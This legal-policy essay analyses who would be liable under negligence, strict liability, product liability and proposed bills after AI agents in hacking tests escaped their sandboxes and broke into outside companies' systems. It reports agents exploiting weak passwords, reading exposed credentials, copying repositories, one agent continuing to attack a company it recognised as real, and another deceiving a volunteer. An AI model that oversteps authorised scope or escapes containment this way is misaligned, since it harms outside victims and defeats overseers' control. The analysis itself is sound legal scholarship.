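A developer breaches its duty if it takes less care than a reasonable evaluator would have taken with the information available at the time. The breach does not depend on how much harm followed. In an example Abungu borrows, two equally drunk drivers are equally negligent even though one hits a mailbox and the other kills two teenagers. Likewise, Anthropic was no more careless in the six runs that ended in break-ins than in any harmless run on the same open connection.

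A claimant can point to several precautions that the developers themselves have identified. Anthropic has named network checks and live monitoring of the logs. OpenAI has said that its current monitoring system would have raised the alarm before the Hugging Face break-in, and that the company could have responded sooner to early signs. Anthropic also thinks Claude probably wouldn't have gone online at all if the prompt had explained which systems it could attack.

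Anthropic also says the safeguards on its released models would have blocked what Claude did. That is weaker evidence of breach, because the tests were meant to measure the model without those safeguards. But Anthropic accepts that such testing is "safe only if the evaluation is appropriately contained", which helps a claimant argue that the company should have checked the containment more carefully.

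A claimant could put most of these statements before a jury, because the hearsay rule does not stop one side from using the other side's own statements against it. However, Federal Rule of Evidence 407 prevents claimants from using safety improvements made after an accident to prove negligence, and California has a similar rule. Both rules aim to avoid discouraging repairs. A jury could therefore probably hear that Anthropic thought better checks would have helped, but not that it later expanded its monitoring. Many federal courts allow evidence of a company's investigation of an accident because they do not consider an investigation a repair. OpenAI's statement about its monitoring system is harder to classify, since it describes what an improvement would have done. A court could admit it if OpenAI claimed that better monitoring had not been feasible.

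None of these statements is an admission of negligence. Almost any accident looks preventable afterwards, and a reasonable evaluator may not have thought of a precaution that would have worked. This defence is stronger for the wording of a prompt than for a failure to check whether a supposedly closed network is open. Anthropic's statements are also weak evidence against Irregular. Anthropic wrote that its partner could have reviewed the logs more thoroughly, but this would normally be hearsay if a claimant used it against Irregular.

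Developers may argue that they followed normal practice, particularly since Calo points out that norms for AI safety are still emerging. Tugboat owners lost a similar argument in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). Their tugs had no working radios to receive storm warnings. Few other tugs carried radios either, but Judge Learned Hand held that a whole industry may be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. Corporate Compliance Insights notes that risk assessments, testing protocols and monitoring practices may matter when a court decides what a company should have anticipated.

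Victims start with little evidence of their own. Lowenstein Sandler notes that in both the OpenAI and Anthropic cases, the party that caused the harm held the main record of it. A lawsuit would let the victim demand that record. A jury can also infer carelessness from the accident itself if such accidents do not normally happen without carelessness and the defendant controlled what went wrong. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Axios that if a self-driving car runs a red light, a court could reasonably find fault without examining the car's data.

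The inference of negligence is stronger for an open network connection than for an escape through an unknown flaw, which even a careful evaluator might fail to prevent. A court could still draw the inference even though Anthropic and Irregular shared control. In *Ybarra v. Spangard* (1944), a patient woke from an appendix operation with an injured shoulder, and the California Supreme Court let him call on everyone who had treated him to explain the injury. A court might treat the two companies the same way.

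### Causation, weak passwords and other people's software

The claimant must show that the break-in would not have happened without the defendant's carelessness. This is easy if the defendant carelessly left a network open, since Claude could not have reached anyone through a closed one. If the complaint is that nobody watched the logs, the claimant must also show that someone watching them would have seen the problem in time to stop the agent. OpenAI's statement about the earlier alert would be very useful evidence of this, if the court admitted it.

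Developers can also point to weaknesses in the victims' own security. Claude got into the outside companies with basic techniques such as exploiting weak passwords and endpoints that required no login. The internal research model read credentials from a debug page that one company had left exposed. The security company's scanner ran unknown packages to check them for malware, but malicious code in a package could steal the company's credentials, which was a serious weakness in a product built to handle malware.

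A claimant's poor security rarely defeats a claim completely, because attackers routinely look for weak passwords and an evaluator should expect its agent to find some. California and most other states instead reduce the damages in proportion to the claimant's share of the fault. If a company lost $500,000 and the jury found it 30% at fault, it would receive $350,000 in California. The reduction can be large, as in *Cabral*, where the jury put 90% of the fault on the driver who died. In many states, a claimant who was mostly at fault receives nothing, and in a few, including Maryland and Virginia, a claimant with any share of the fault receives nothing.

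OpenAI could also blame JFrog, whose software contained the flaws that OpenAI's agents used. This would not remove OpenAI's responsibility, since one reason to monitor a sandbox is that software has unknown flaws. In California, defendants who share responsibility for an economic loss are each liable for all of it. Hugging Face could therefore collect its full recoverable loss from OpenAI, which would have to pursue JFrog for any contribution. The users who left their Hugging Face credentials exposed may also share the blame, but their carelessness does not automatically count as Hugging Face's.

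### Damage and the economic loss rule

In *Spartan Steel v Martin* (1973), contractors carelessly cut the power cable to an English factory. The factory recovered the value of the metal spoiling in its furnace and the profit it would have made on that metal, since both losses came from damage to its property. It recovered nothing for four further melts that the power cut prevented, because that loss was purely economic. American courts draw much the same distinction, which they call the economic loss rule.

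California's leading recent decision, *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), concerned a gas leak that lasted nearly four months and led thousands of people to leave their homes. Local businesses lost customers and sued the gas company. The state's Supreme Court rejected their claims because they had suffered no personal injury or property damage, and because if they could sue, there would be no clear way to exclude others, such as their suppliers.

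If a court classed all of Hugging Face's investigation and repair costs as purely economic loss, a negligence claim would probably fail even if OpenAI had been grossly careless. The CFAA expressly counts such costs as loss, but claimants must prove intentional access. A victim of a careless test may therefore be unable to recover its investigation costs under either law.

Hugging Face could argue that its property was damaged, because nobody can safely use a server after an intruder has had administrator-level control of it. Courts have disagreed about similar arguments in insurance disputes. In 2000 a federal court in Arizona found that a power cut that wiped a company's computer settings had caused physical damage. In 2003 the Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that damage to software and data was not damage to tangible property.

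Hugging Face could also argue that the reason for the rule doesn't apply. The agents entered its own systems, so compensating it would not require a court to compensate everyone who relies on its website. This is a good argument, but California's recognised exception does not fit well. In *J'Aire v. Gregory* (1979), a restaurant could sue a builder whose delays had cost it business, largely because the building work was meant to benefit the restaurant, whereas nobody ran the ExploitGym test to benefit Hugging Face.

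Some other states allow such claims more readily. In *Dittman v. UPMC* (2018), the Pennsylvania Supreme Court let employees sue a hospital group for financial losses from a theft of their data. It held that the rule against negligence claims for purely financial loss did not apply because the duty to protect the data did not come from a contract. The volunteer whom the UK institute's agent targeted would find it harder to recover damages in England, because he may have lost only time, which English courts seldom compensate in negligence.

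### Trespass to chattels

Trespass to chattels is a tort that covers interference with someone's movable property, including a computer. Victims whose losses are excluded by the economic loss rule can try this claim instead, but *Intel v. Hamidi* limits it in California. Kourosh Hamidi, a former Intel engineer, sent six rounds of critical emails to as many as 35,000 of the company's employees. Intel complained that its staff had spent time reading the emails and trying to block them. The California Supreme Court held, by four votes to three, that this lost time did not support a claim, because the emails had neither damaged Intel's computers nor impaired how they worked.

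Copying four repositories would probably not be enough either, and Hugging Face could not rely on the cost of investigating instead. It would need to show, for instance, that the code the agents ran had slowed its servers or forced it to take them offline. The owners of the 15 systems that ran Claude's malicious package have a better argument that their machines were impaired.

They would still have to prove intent, meaning that the defendant either aimed to use or interfere with the property or was substantially certain that interference would result. A mistake about who owns the property is no excuse, but Anthropic's staff did not mean Claude to touch any machine outside the exercise. A claim for careless interference is a negligence claim, so the problem of economic loss arises again.

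### What AB 316 changes

California's AB 316 added section 1714.46 to the Civil Code, and LASST relies on that section in its suit against OpenAI. The section bars defendants from blaming an AI's autonomy for the harm. Without this rule, Anthropic could have argued that Claude Opus 4.7 broke the chain of causation when it recognised that a company was real and kept attacking it.

That argument might have failed anyway. MultiState's *Who Pays When AI Causes Harm?* describes a Canadian case in which Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a grieving passenger that he could claim a discount after his flight. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity" responsible for its own words. AB 316 still helps claimants because they no longer have to argue the point.

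AB 316 does not create a new claim or make developers liable without fault. It expressly lets defendants present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others, so OpenAI can still argue that no reasonable developer would have expected its agents to cooperate, that the flaw in Artifactory was unknown, or that a victim used weak passwords.

The defence that the agents decided to do it is banned, but the foreseeability argument, that nobody could have predicted they would, is permitted and may succeed. The two may be hard to separate because a lawyer could present much the same evidence for both. A judge would have to keep the jury's attention on what OpenAI's staff should have expected. The section also does not change the economic loss rule.

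The Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology, includes a similar ban in a model bill on product liability. The bill would also void contracts that shift a frontier developer's liability onto other businesses.

### The CLAIM Act

Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, has proposed a larger change. On 7 October 2026 she released a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act, according to her press release in Targeted News Service. The bill would make developers responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care, according to The Next Web's *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear, Bloomberg says* (2026).

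A claimant would then not have to prove breach, so disputes about log monitoring or Anthropic's reliance on Irregular would matter much less. This would help claimants most in a case like OpenAI's, where the agents used an unknown flaw and a jury might find the sandbox reasonable. The claimant would presumably still have to prove that the agent caused the harm. Unless the final text covers financial losses, a company in Hugging Face's position could establish responsibility and still recover little.

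The Next Web also reports a reason for such a change from Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, who warned that current law might hold nobody liable when an agent does something that would be criminal if a person did it. That is true if the developer took proper care, but it is less clearly true of these tests, whose developers have described several things they could have done better.

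Trahan released the CLAIM Act as a discussion draft to get comments before formally introducing a bill. She does not appear to have introduced one since.

### Hugging Face's decision not to sue

Hugging Face was the most promising claimant, because it detected the intrusion itself and OpenAI has published a detailed account of what its agents did there. But its chief executive, Clément Delangue, has said that he will not sue. The other companies whose systems agents entered are mostly unnamed, and at least some of them had weak security, which a defendant would bring up.

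Without such a claim, courts may not decide the main questions about negligence in AI testing for some time. The known suits against OpenAI rely on other laws, so their judges need not rule on what care an evaluator owes to outsiders or whether investigation costs count as damage. Even a successful negligence claim might not resolve these questions, since most cases settle and only a decision on appeal would bind other courts.

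This is awkward for the Trump administration, which prefers liability to new safety rules, because a policy that relies on lawsuits needs victims who are willing to sue. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress that the best way to guarantee safety is to make creators "liable for what they build and generate". But *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) found few precedents on who must pay for a rogue agent or how careful developers have to be.

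Delangue could change his mind, since California generally allows two or three years for such claims, depending on the loss. Even if he doesn't, any insurer that paid for Hugging Face's investigation could normally take over the company's claim and sue OpenAI to recover the money, unless Hugging Face had already given up its rights.

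## Strict liability: answering for the harm without proof of fault

Under strict liability, a developer whose agent ruins a stranger's servers would lose even if it had taken every reasonable precaution, because the claimant does not have to show that anyone was careless. The same developer should win a negligence case. The claimant also does not have to show wrongdoing by an employee, as a vicarious liability claim would require. Strict liability therefore seems to suit cases where an agent attacks outsiders without anyone having told it to.

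American courts impose strict liability in only a few situations. Those closest to a hacking test involve abnormally dangerous activities, wild animals and defective products.

### Abnormally dangerous activities

In the English case *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868), water from a mill owner's new reservoir ran through forgotten shafts and flooded a neighbour's mine. The mill owner had hired contractors and knew nothing about the shafts, but the House of Lords held him liable. American courts developed a broader rule from this case and applied it to blasting and certain poisons. In *Luthringer v. Moore* (1948), a pest exterminator released cyanide gas in a basement, and the gas seeped into a pharmacy and poisoned an employee. The California Supreme Court held the exterminator liable without proof of negligence, partly because few people used the gas.

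Many courts follow the Restatement (Second) of Torts, a summary of American case law. Under section 519, people who carry on an abnormally dangerous activity are liable for the harm it does to other people or their property, even if they took the utmost care. Section 520 lists six factors for deciding which activities qualify. The judge weighs them together, so a claimant need not satisfy all six.

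| Factor in section 520 | Application to a hacking test |
|---|---|
| High degree of risk | Tiny in one run, but considerable over thousands |
| Likelihood that the harm will be great | Modest harm so far, though a hospital's computers could be next |
| Reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk | Disputed, and probably decisive |
| Activity not in common use | Favours the victim |
| Activity unsuited to the place | Hard to apply online, though a test with a live connection is a little like blasting in a town |
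| Danger outweighs value to the community | Favours the developer, because the tests show what a model could do if misused |

The main factor in *Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad v. American Cyanamid* (1990) was whether reasonable care could have prevented the accident. A tank car leaked a toxic chemical near Chicago, and the railway had to pay almost $1 million for the clean-up. It sued the manufacturer that had shipped the chemical. Judge Richard Posner rejected strict liability because the chemical did not tend to corrode tank cars. It leaked because somebody had been careless, and a negligence claim could deal with that.

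Anthropic's break-ins look much like that leak, since checking the network connection would probably have prevented them. OpenAI's agents used an unknown flaw, but the company could probably have run the test without the link that let them out. But a developer that argues ordinary care makes hacking tests safe invites the question of why it did not take that care. It might accept that risk, because a negligence claim for purely financial loss may fail anyway.

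A claimant would reply that containment will work less well as models improve. LaCasse reports that witnesses at the Senate hearing in September mostly agreed that frontier systems will outgrow their developers' control, even inside test environments that are supposed to contain them. If that happens, the argument for strict liability will be much stronger. For now, the risk seems avoidable, at least in ordinary capture-the-flag tests, because the agent can attack a practice machine on a network with no outside connection.

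Whether the activity is in common use depends on how the court describes it. Many people use AI, but very few order an agent with its safeguards switched off to break into computers. The second description is fairer because the danger comes from the hacking and the missing safeguards. Courts took the same approach to explosives, treating blasting as not in common use because most people never do it, even though it is routine in construction.

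Section 20 of the Restatement (Third) of Torts reduces the test to two requirements: the activity must not be in common use, and it must create a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone involved takes reasonable care. The activity's social value is no longer a separate factor, so Ryan Calo's prediction that courts will not impose strict liability on AI they see as useful may be less reliable in states that adopt the newer test. But "everyone" includes contractors such as Irregular, so a developer could argue against strict liability by pointing to precautions that any of them might have taken.

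Even if a court accepted that hacking tests are abnormally dangerous, a claimant would still have to show a kind of harm that strict liability covers. The newer test covers only injury to people and physical damage to property, and the older one is not much broader. Hugging Face's investigation costs would probably fall outside both, for much the same reasons that they are hard to recover in negligence.

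English law is even less generous to claimants. The rule in *Rylands* protects interests in land against dangerous things that escape from the defendant's land, and in *Transco v Stockport* (2003) the House of Lords confined it to exceptional dangers. An agent that travels over the internet to copy files is hard to fit within that rule. In *Burnie Port Authority v General Jones* (1994), the High Court of Australia absorbed the rule into negligence.

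### Tigers, dogs and straying cattle

Jack Nelson, a security chief and lawyer at the software company Ivanti, told Tucker that if you own a tiger and don't lock its cage, you are responsible for what it does, because you knew what could happen. The comparison suits the break-ins well. Nelson was not sure that the models really are like tigers in unlocked cages, but he thought it was a decent way to think about them.

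This describes negligence well, since Nelson blames the owner for the missing lock. The law on tigers is stricter. The keeper of a wild animal is liable for the injuries it causes, however good the lock was, if they result from the kind of danger such animals pose. If courts applied that rule to AI agents, OpenAI's sandbox would not affect its liability.

The animal's character does not matter either. In *Behrens v Bertram Mills Circus* (1957), a circus elephant frightened by a small dog chased it and knocked down a booth, injuring a woman inside. Mr Justice Devlin accepted that this elephant was no more dangerous than a cow, but still held the circus liable because elephants as a species are dangerous. He added that if a man had a heart attack on finding an escaped tiger on his bed, the tiger's friendly intentions would not matter. On that approach, a court would not need to decide whether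 Claude Mythos 5 sincerely believed it was in a simulation.

The owner of a dog or other domestic animal, by contrast, is strictly liable only if the owner knows or has reason to know that the particular animal has an abnormal tendency to do harm. Elimu Kajunju's argument that only the first company could plead ignorance is stronger here than in hacking law, because the owner needs to know only about the tendency, not about the attack in progress. A developer that had found break-ins in its own logs would be like the owner of a dog that has already bitten someone. Another company's disclosure would be weaker evidence, since one dog's bite does not prove that another dog is dangerous.

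The old rules on straying livestock may be the closest match. Cattle that wander into a neighbour's field are looking for food, much as OpenAI's agents were looking for answers, and in both cases the damage comes from the intrusion. England's Animals Act 1971 makes the owner of straying livestock liable for damage to the neighbour's land and property without proof of fault. The owner is also liable for the neighbour's reasonable expenses in finding out who owns the animals, which are roughly comparable to a company's expenses in investigating an intruder.

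These rules all apply to animals, however, and no court appears to have extended them to software. Judges sometimes reason by analogy, but a court willing to hold developers strictly liable for hacking tests could more easily classify the tests as abnormally dangerous activities. The comparison is more useful to a legislature, particularly the point about investigation costs.

### Product liability and a prototype that nobody sold

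In *Greenman v. Yuba Power Products* (1963), a piece of wood flew out of a combination power tool and hit its owner on the forehead. The California Supreme Court held that a manufacturer is strictly liable when an article it "places on the market" has a defect that injures someone. The same court extended this protection to bystanders in 1969.

American courts used to doubt that software was a product, but that doubt is fading. UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* cites *Garcia v. Character.AI*, in which a court let a product liability claim proceed against a chatbot's developer.

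The research model that did most of the hacking at Hugging Face was never on the market. A manufacturer normally has to sell a product, or supply it commercially in some other way, before it can be strictly liable for a defect. For example, a car maker whose prototype crashes through the factory fence might be negligent, but it would not normally be strictly liable for a defective product because it had not sold or supplied the car.

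Several of the Claude incidents involved models that Anthropic offered to customers at some point, but the company ran those tests for itself, without the safeguards that customers get. Anthropic could argue that the system that broke into the outside companies was not the product it sells. The clearest case of supply is the UK institute's test of Claude Mythos 5, because another organisation was using Anthropic's model. But it is unclear whether giving a model to a government tester counts as commercial supply, and the volunteer the agent targeted apparently suffered no injury or property damage.

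Victims could struggle to hold Irregular strictly liable, even though a test environment with an open connection sounds defective. A court could well regard custom test environments as a service, which strict product liability does not cover. The economic loss rule would again be an obstacle, because product liability generally covers physical injury and damage to property other than the product.

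The European Union's Directive 2024/2853 on liability for defective products expressly covers software. Axios expects the directive to make claims over defective commercial AI easier. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, so it does not cover the disclosed incidents.

American law excludes a prototype like OpenAI's more clearly than the directive does. "Putting into service" means the first use of a product in the EU in the course of a commercial activity, if it has not already been placed on the market, and a manufacturer includes a company that makes a product for its own use. A claimant could therefore argue that a developer puts a model into service when it starts testing it in an EU office. The developer would reply that testing a product is different from using it. The wording allows either reading, but a test run entirely in San Francisco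 would involve no use in the EU.

Hugging Face could not claim in any case, because only natural persons can. They can recover for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data. They cannot recover for property used exclusively for professional purposes or for data used for professional purposes. An individual might have a claim, for example, if an escaped agent deleted their family photographs.

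In the United States, the AI LEAD Act, which Hawley introduced with the Democratic senator Dick Durbin in 2025, would apply product liability law to AI systems. The federal attorney general, state attorneys general and private claimants could all sue under it, according to a summary from the Senate Judiciary Committee. The law firm Leake & Andersson notes in *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* that it is uncertain whether the Trump administration would support the bill. Even with that support, the bill would leave the prototype problem largely unsolved because it focuses on deployed systems.

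### Bills in New York and Rhode Island

Two state bills avoid these categories by basing liability on what the agent did. New York Assembly member Alex Bores introduced A8833 in June 2025, and four members of the Rhode Island House introduced H8052 in February 2026. Both would make a developer liable for an injury its system caused, "regardless of the degree of care" the developer took, if the same conduct by "an adult human of sound mind" would be negligence, an intentional tort or a crime.

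This is Paul Ohm's idea of substituting an employee for the agent, written as a rule of civil liability. The bills also require the court to presume that the system had the required state of mind if a person who acted the same way would have had it. The developer may try to rebut this presumption, but not by arguing that software has no mind.

The New York State Assembly's *Understanding Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) and the Rhode Island General Assembly's *An Act Relating to Courts and Civil Procedure* (2026) differ in ways that matter for tests.

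| | New York A8833 | Rhode Island H8052 |
|---|---|---|
| Systems | Models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost above $100 million | Any AI system |
| Claimants | People who were not using the model | Anyone injured |
| No strict liability if a user or intermediary... | intended the conduct or could reasonably have anticipated it | intended the conduct or caused it by negligence |
| Effect of the developer's defences | Defeat strict liability only | Defeat all liability, including ordinary negligence |

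An "intermediary" here is anyone who modified the system, for example by fine-tuning it or building tools and instructions around it (scaffolding).

The exception for users makes sense when a developer sells a model to somebody who then misuses it, but it works badly when the developer is the user, as OpenAI was in the Hugging Face case. If a jury decided that OpenAI should have anticipated the break-in and was negligent, OpenAI would not be strictly liable under a literal reading of either bill, and Hugging Face would have to rely on a negligence claim that the economic loss rule might defeat. If the jury decided instead that OpenAI had been careful and could not have anticipated the break-in, strict liability would apply. A careless developer could then owe less than a careful one, at least if "injuries" in the bills includes financial losses, which neither bill makes clear.

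A judge would probably resist that result, and the drafters could prevent it by stating that a developer is not a user of its own model. The exception would still matter in tests involving other organisations. Under the Rhode Island bill, Anthropic might avoid strict liability if Irregular had scaffolded Claude and Irregular's negligence had led to the break-ins, or if the UK institute, as the user, had carelessly left its agent unsupervised.

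Both bills give developers two defences. The first applies when the system met the standard of care for a human doing the same job. It would rarely help after a break-in, since a professional security tester confirms which systems the client has authorised before attacking, and Claude Opus 4.7 kept going even after it recognised a real company. The second covers a "capabilities failure", in which the system performs worse than the user expected but does nothing that would be wrongful in a human. Agents that succeeded in breaking into computers do not fit that description.

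If an AI system in Rhode Island performs as well as a careful human but still injures someone, the victim can currently argue that a safer design would have prevented the injury. H8052 would bar that claim too, because its defences are "absolute". Part of the defence is also badly drafted, since it refers to a "covered model" that the bill never defines.

Senator Victoria Gu, who sponsored an earlier version of the bill, said that version focused narrowly on accidents, in which a system "does something harmful that the user never intended" (What's Up Newp, 2025). The Rhode Island Business Coalition (2026) opposed H8052, arguing that it would create strict liability for harm to non-users. The bill is broader than the coalition's description because it does not exclude users.

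Neither bill has made much progress. The New York bill went back to the Assembly's science and technology committee on 7 January 2026, according to BillTrack50's *NY A08833* (2025), and it will lapse when the legislative session ends at the end of the year. In Rhode Island, a House committee recommended on 26 March that H8052 be held for further study, according to BillTrack50's *RI H8052* (2026). The state's 2026 session has since ended, so the bill's supporters would have to reintroduce it.

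### What Ohm asked Congress to do

Liu reports that Ohm asked lawmakers at the Senate hearing to consider strict liability when an agent kills or injures someone or damages critical infrastructure. LaCasse adds that Ohm would apply it to both developers and deployers, and that he separately suggested amending the CFAA so that people could sue them for losses from an agent's cyberattack.

The first proposal would not cover the incidents that led to the hearing, because nobody was hurt. Its scope would depend heavily on the definition of critical infrastructure. The US government's list of critical sectors includes information technology and government services, so a broad definition might cover an attack on Hugging Face or on a portal like Medicare's. But a claimant would still have to show damage, and copying files might not be enough. Ohm's second proposal would therefore help these victims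 more, provided Congress dropped the requirement of intentional access.

In a statement to a Senate forum on AI before these incidents, Mackenzie Arnold recommended strict liability for attacks on critical infrastructure and for harm from biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons. Arnold noted that Congress had already made companies strictly liable for releasing hazardous chemicals into the environment. That law is also a useful model because it lets people recover the necessary costs of responding to a spill. A similar provision for computer intrusions would compensate Hugging Face without a debate over whether a server counts as damaged.

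A model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026) would impose strict liability on those who "develop and release" the most powerful systems, but only if the systems cause catastrophic harm. It probably wouldn't cover a test of an unreleased model, and no incident disclosed so far has been catastrophic.

Hawley asked at the hearing why the rule should not simply be "if you break it, you pay for it", which is strict liability. Yet Roll Call describes his bill as making companies liable for reckless design. Under that standard, a company that broke something while taking care would pay nothing.

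### Whether safety tests should be an exception

The main objection to strict liability for these tests is that the tests protect the public. A developer that learns in a laboratory test that its model can break into hospital computer systems can add safeguards before release. Making the developer pay for every accident, however careful it was, seems to punish it for testing. The burden would be heaviest for nonprofits and small contractors, which could not easily buy insurance against what someone else's model might do.

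A defendant can act reasonably and still owe compensation. In *Vincent v. Lake Erie Transportation* (1910), a steamship's crew kept it tied to a dock during a violent storm, and the waves threw it against the dock. The Minnesota Supreme Court agreed that leaving would have been foolish, but made the shipowner pay for the damage because he had saved his ship at the dock owner's expense. The case is not a precedent for accidents, because the crew chose to keep the ship there, whereas OpenAI did not choose to use Hugging Face's servers. But it does show that a court can order a company to pay without finding that it should have cancelled the test.

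In 1972, the legal theorist George Fletcher argued more broadly that someone who imposes a much greater risk on others than they receive in return should pay for the harm. Drivers expose each other to similar risks, so it is fair for each to put up with the accidents that happen despite reasonable care. Hugging Face did not expose OpenAI to a similar risk by running hundreds of hacking agents of its own, so on Fletcher's view it has a strong claim even if OpenAI was careful.

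If the public benefits from the tests, it could also share the cost. Since 1988 the United States has compensated people injured by certain vaccines from a fund financed by a small tax on each dose, and claimants do not have to prove that the manufacturer did anything wrong. A levy on frontier developers could compensate victims of intrusions in the same way. For small evaluators, a legislature could put the liability on the company that trained the model, as the New York bill does. That company would then pay for harm caused by tests it does not control, so it would want a say in how evaluators run them.

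The Future of Life Institute also argues that victims cannot prove negligence when only the developer has the evidence about a model's design and testing. This is less true of the 2026 incidents than of most accidents, because OpenAI and Anthropic published long accounts of what went wrong. But they had no general duty to publish so much, and lawyers may advise them to publish less next time. A victim would also still need to learn that an agent had been in its systems, and strict liability does not guarantee that.

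On balance, there is a good case for making developers pay for the cleanup even when they took care, because the sums are modest for a large developer and the victims had no part in the test. The case for unlimited liability is weaker, because it might bankrupt a careful evaluator after one unforeseeable accident.

### Crimes without a mental element

Some crimes also require no proof of fault. Lawyers call many of them public welfare offences. These mostly concern food, medicines, pollution and other matters in which one company's mistake can hurt many people. The penalties are usually light by the standards of criminal law.

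The leading American cases involve the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. Joseph Dotterweich was the president and general manager of a Buffalo company that repackaged drugs from manufacturers. It shipped some that were mislabelled or below strength. The jury could not agree on whether the company was guilty but convicted Dotterweich, although there was no evidence that he had known about the shipments. In *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction five to four. It held that the offence covered everyone with "a responsible share" in the transaction, and accepted that this could be hard on people who had done nothing consciously wrong.

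*United States v. Park* (1975) extended the idea to John Park, the president of Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees. Inspectors found rats in its Baltimore warehouse, wrote to him about them, and found more on their next visit. Park said he had asked his staff to deal with the problem and could not have done anything more constructive. The Court upheld his conviction because he had the authority to prevent or correct the violation and had not done so. An executive can escape conviction by showing that he was "powerless" to prevent the violation. Park was fined $250, but the offence can carry up to a year in prison. In *United States v. DeCoster* (2016), a federal appeals court upheld three-month sentences for two egg company executives after a salmonella outbreak.

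This rule, called the responsible corporate officer doctrine, would fit the managers of an AI developer well. The executives who reportedly received warnings about poor monitoring at OpenAI are in a similar position to Park after he received the inspectors' letter. A prosecutor would not need to prove that they expected an escape, only that they had the power to improve the monitoring or stop the tests.

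But the doctrine makes officers answer for a violation that has already occurred, and an accidental break-in violates no strict liability statute. As Alston & Bird (2026) point out, the CFAA requires proof of knowledge or intent, and courts cannot remove that requirement. Even when a statute does not mention a mental element, the Supreme Court usually presumes that Congress meant to require one, particularly if the penalty is severe. In *Staples v. United States* (1994), it held that a man could not be guilty of possessing an unregistered machine gun unless he knew that his rifle could fire automatically, partly because the offence carried up to ten years in prison. Some hacking offences have maximum sentences at least that long.

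English courts apply a similar presumption. In *Sweet v Parsley* (1970), the House of Lords quashed the conviction of a teacher whose tenants had smoked cannabis in her farmhouse without her knowledge. The Computer Misuse Act rules out strict liability even without this presumption, because it expressly requires knowledge that the access is unauthorised.

### What a strict offence would look like

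A legislature that wanted a public welfare offence for hacking tests would have to write a new one. It could require every evaluator to list the computers that an agent may enter, and make it an offence if the agent enters any other. The prosecutor would have to prove that the test took place, which computers were on the list, and that the agent entered one that wasn't. Neither anyone's state of mind nor the quality of the sandbox would affect liability.

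On those terms, OpenAI would be guilty for the break-in at Hugging Face, and Anthropic for the break-in at each outside company that Claude got into. The UK institute's case would be less certain, since its agent mainly deceived people and did not break into their computers itself. A doctrine like Park's would also make whoever had the authority to stop the test guilty. That person would often be a senior manager, which is better than blaming the engineer on duty, as prosecutors arguably did with the backup driver in Tempe.

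Alternatively, the offence could be running a dangerous agent on a network with an unapproved outside connection, whether or not the agent broke into anything. Britain's Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 works somewhat like this. Employers commit an offence if they expose the public to health or safety risks, unless they prove that it was not reasonably practicable to do more. In a 1993 case about the Science Museum in London, the Court of Appeal held that prosecutors did not have to show that anyone had inhaled bacteria from the museum's cooling system, because the risk was enough. A similar offence for AI tests would treat Anthropic's harmless runs on the open connection the same as the six that ended in break-ins, which seems right because luck was the main difference between them.

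The objection to all strict liability offences is that a conviction publicly blames people as well as costing them money, and it is unjust to blame someone who did everything a reasonable person could have done. A manager's criminal record carries that blame, whereas a company that pays Hugging Face's bills is only compensating a victim. The Model Penal Code reflects much of this objection. It generally allows strict liability only for minor "violations", which carry a fine and do not count as crimes.

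Defenders of the *Park* rule reply that executives choose their jobs, are paid well for them and can refuse to run an activity they cannot control. Park is not a very sympathetic example of an innocent executive, since inspectors had warned him about the rats, but the rule as the Court stated it does not require a warning. A head of testing at Anthropic who had never heard of the misunderstanding with Irregular could be convicted under it if that person had the authority to order a check of the network.

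Australia's federal Criminal Code takes a middle position. Defendants charged with a strict liability offence can rely on a reasonable mistake of fact, but only if they actually considered whether the fact was true. An evaluator would have a defence if they had checked the connection and received a false reading, but not if they had never thought about it. Anthropic's staff believed the network was closed, so their defence would depend on whether it was reasonable to trust a contractor's environment without checking it. A court would ask almost the same question in a negligence case, but a conviction would not require the victim to have suffered a kind of loss that negligence law covers.

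## Which rules would make tests safer

Checking the network connection would probably have prevented Anthropic's break-ins, but it would have taken time and money. How much a developer spends on such precautions depends partly on how much liability it expects to avoid. The choice of rule therefore affects how many break-ins happen, as well as who pays for them.

### What a precaution is worth

Lawyers often compare the cost of a precaution with the cost of an accident by using a formula from *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947). In January 1944 the barge *Anna C* broke loose from a pier in New York, hit a tanker's propeller and began to leak. Nearby tugs had pumps that could have kept the barge afloat, but its attendant had left 21 hours earlier and nobody was aboard to raise the alarm. Judge Learned Hand held that the barge company should have had someone aboard during working hours,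 and made the company bear a third of the loss from the sinking. He wrote that liability depends on whether the burden of a precaution (B) is less than the probability of an accident (P) multiplied by the loss it would cause (L), or B < PL.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a hacking test has a 4% chance of causing $5 million of harm to outsiders. Checking the network costs $40,000 and cuts the chance to 1%. Isolating the test on separate hardware costs another $120,000 and cuts the chance to 0.2%.

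| Precautions | Cost | Chance of an accident | Expected harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 4% | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| Check | $40,000 | 1% | $50,000 | $90,000 |
| Check and isolation | $160,000 | 0.2% | $10,000 | $170,000 |

The check is worthwhile because it costs $40,000 and prevents $150,000 of expected harm. The isolation costs $120,000 and prevents only another $40,000, so under Hand's formula a developer that skips it is not negligent, even though one test in a hundred will still go badly wrong. Isolation would be worth its cost if an accident could cause more than $15 million of harm, as it might if the agent could shut down a hospital's computers.

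### The effect on the number of tests

The economist Steven Shavell compared the two main civil rules in *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980). A strictly liable developer pays for its precautions and for any harm, so it bears the full total in the table and chooses the cheapest option, the check alone. Under negligence, a developer that skips the check expects to pay $200,000 in damages, while one that does the check spends $40,000 and owes nothing for the accidents that still happen. Both rules therefore lead to the same precaution if victims always sue and courts make no mistakes.

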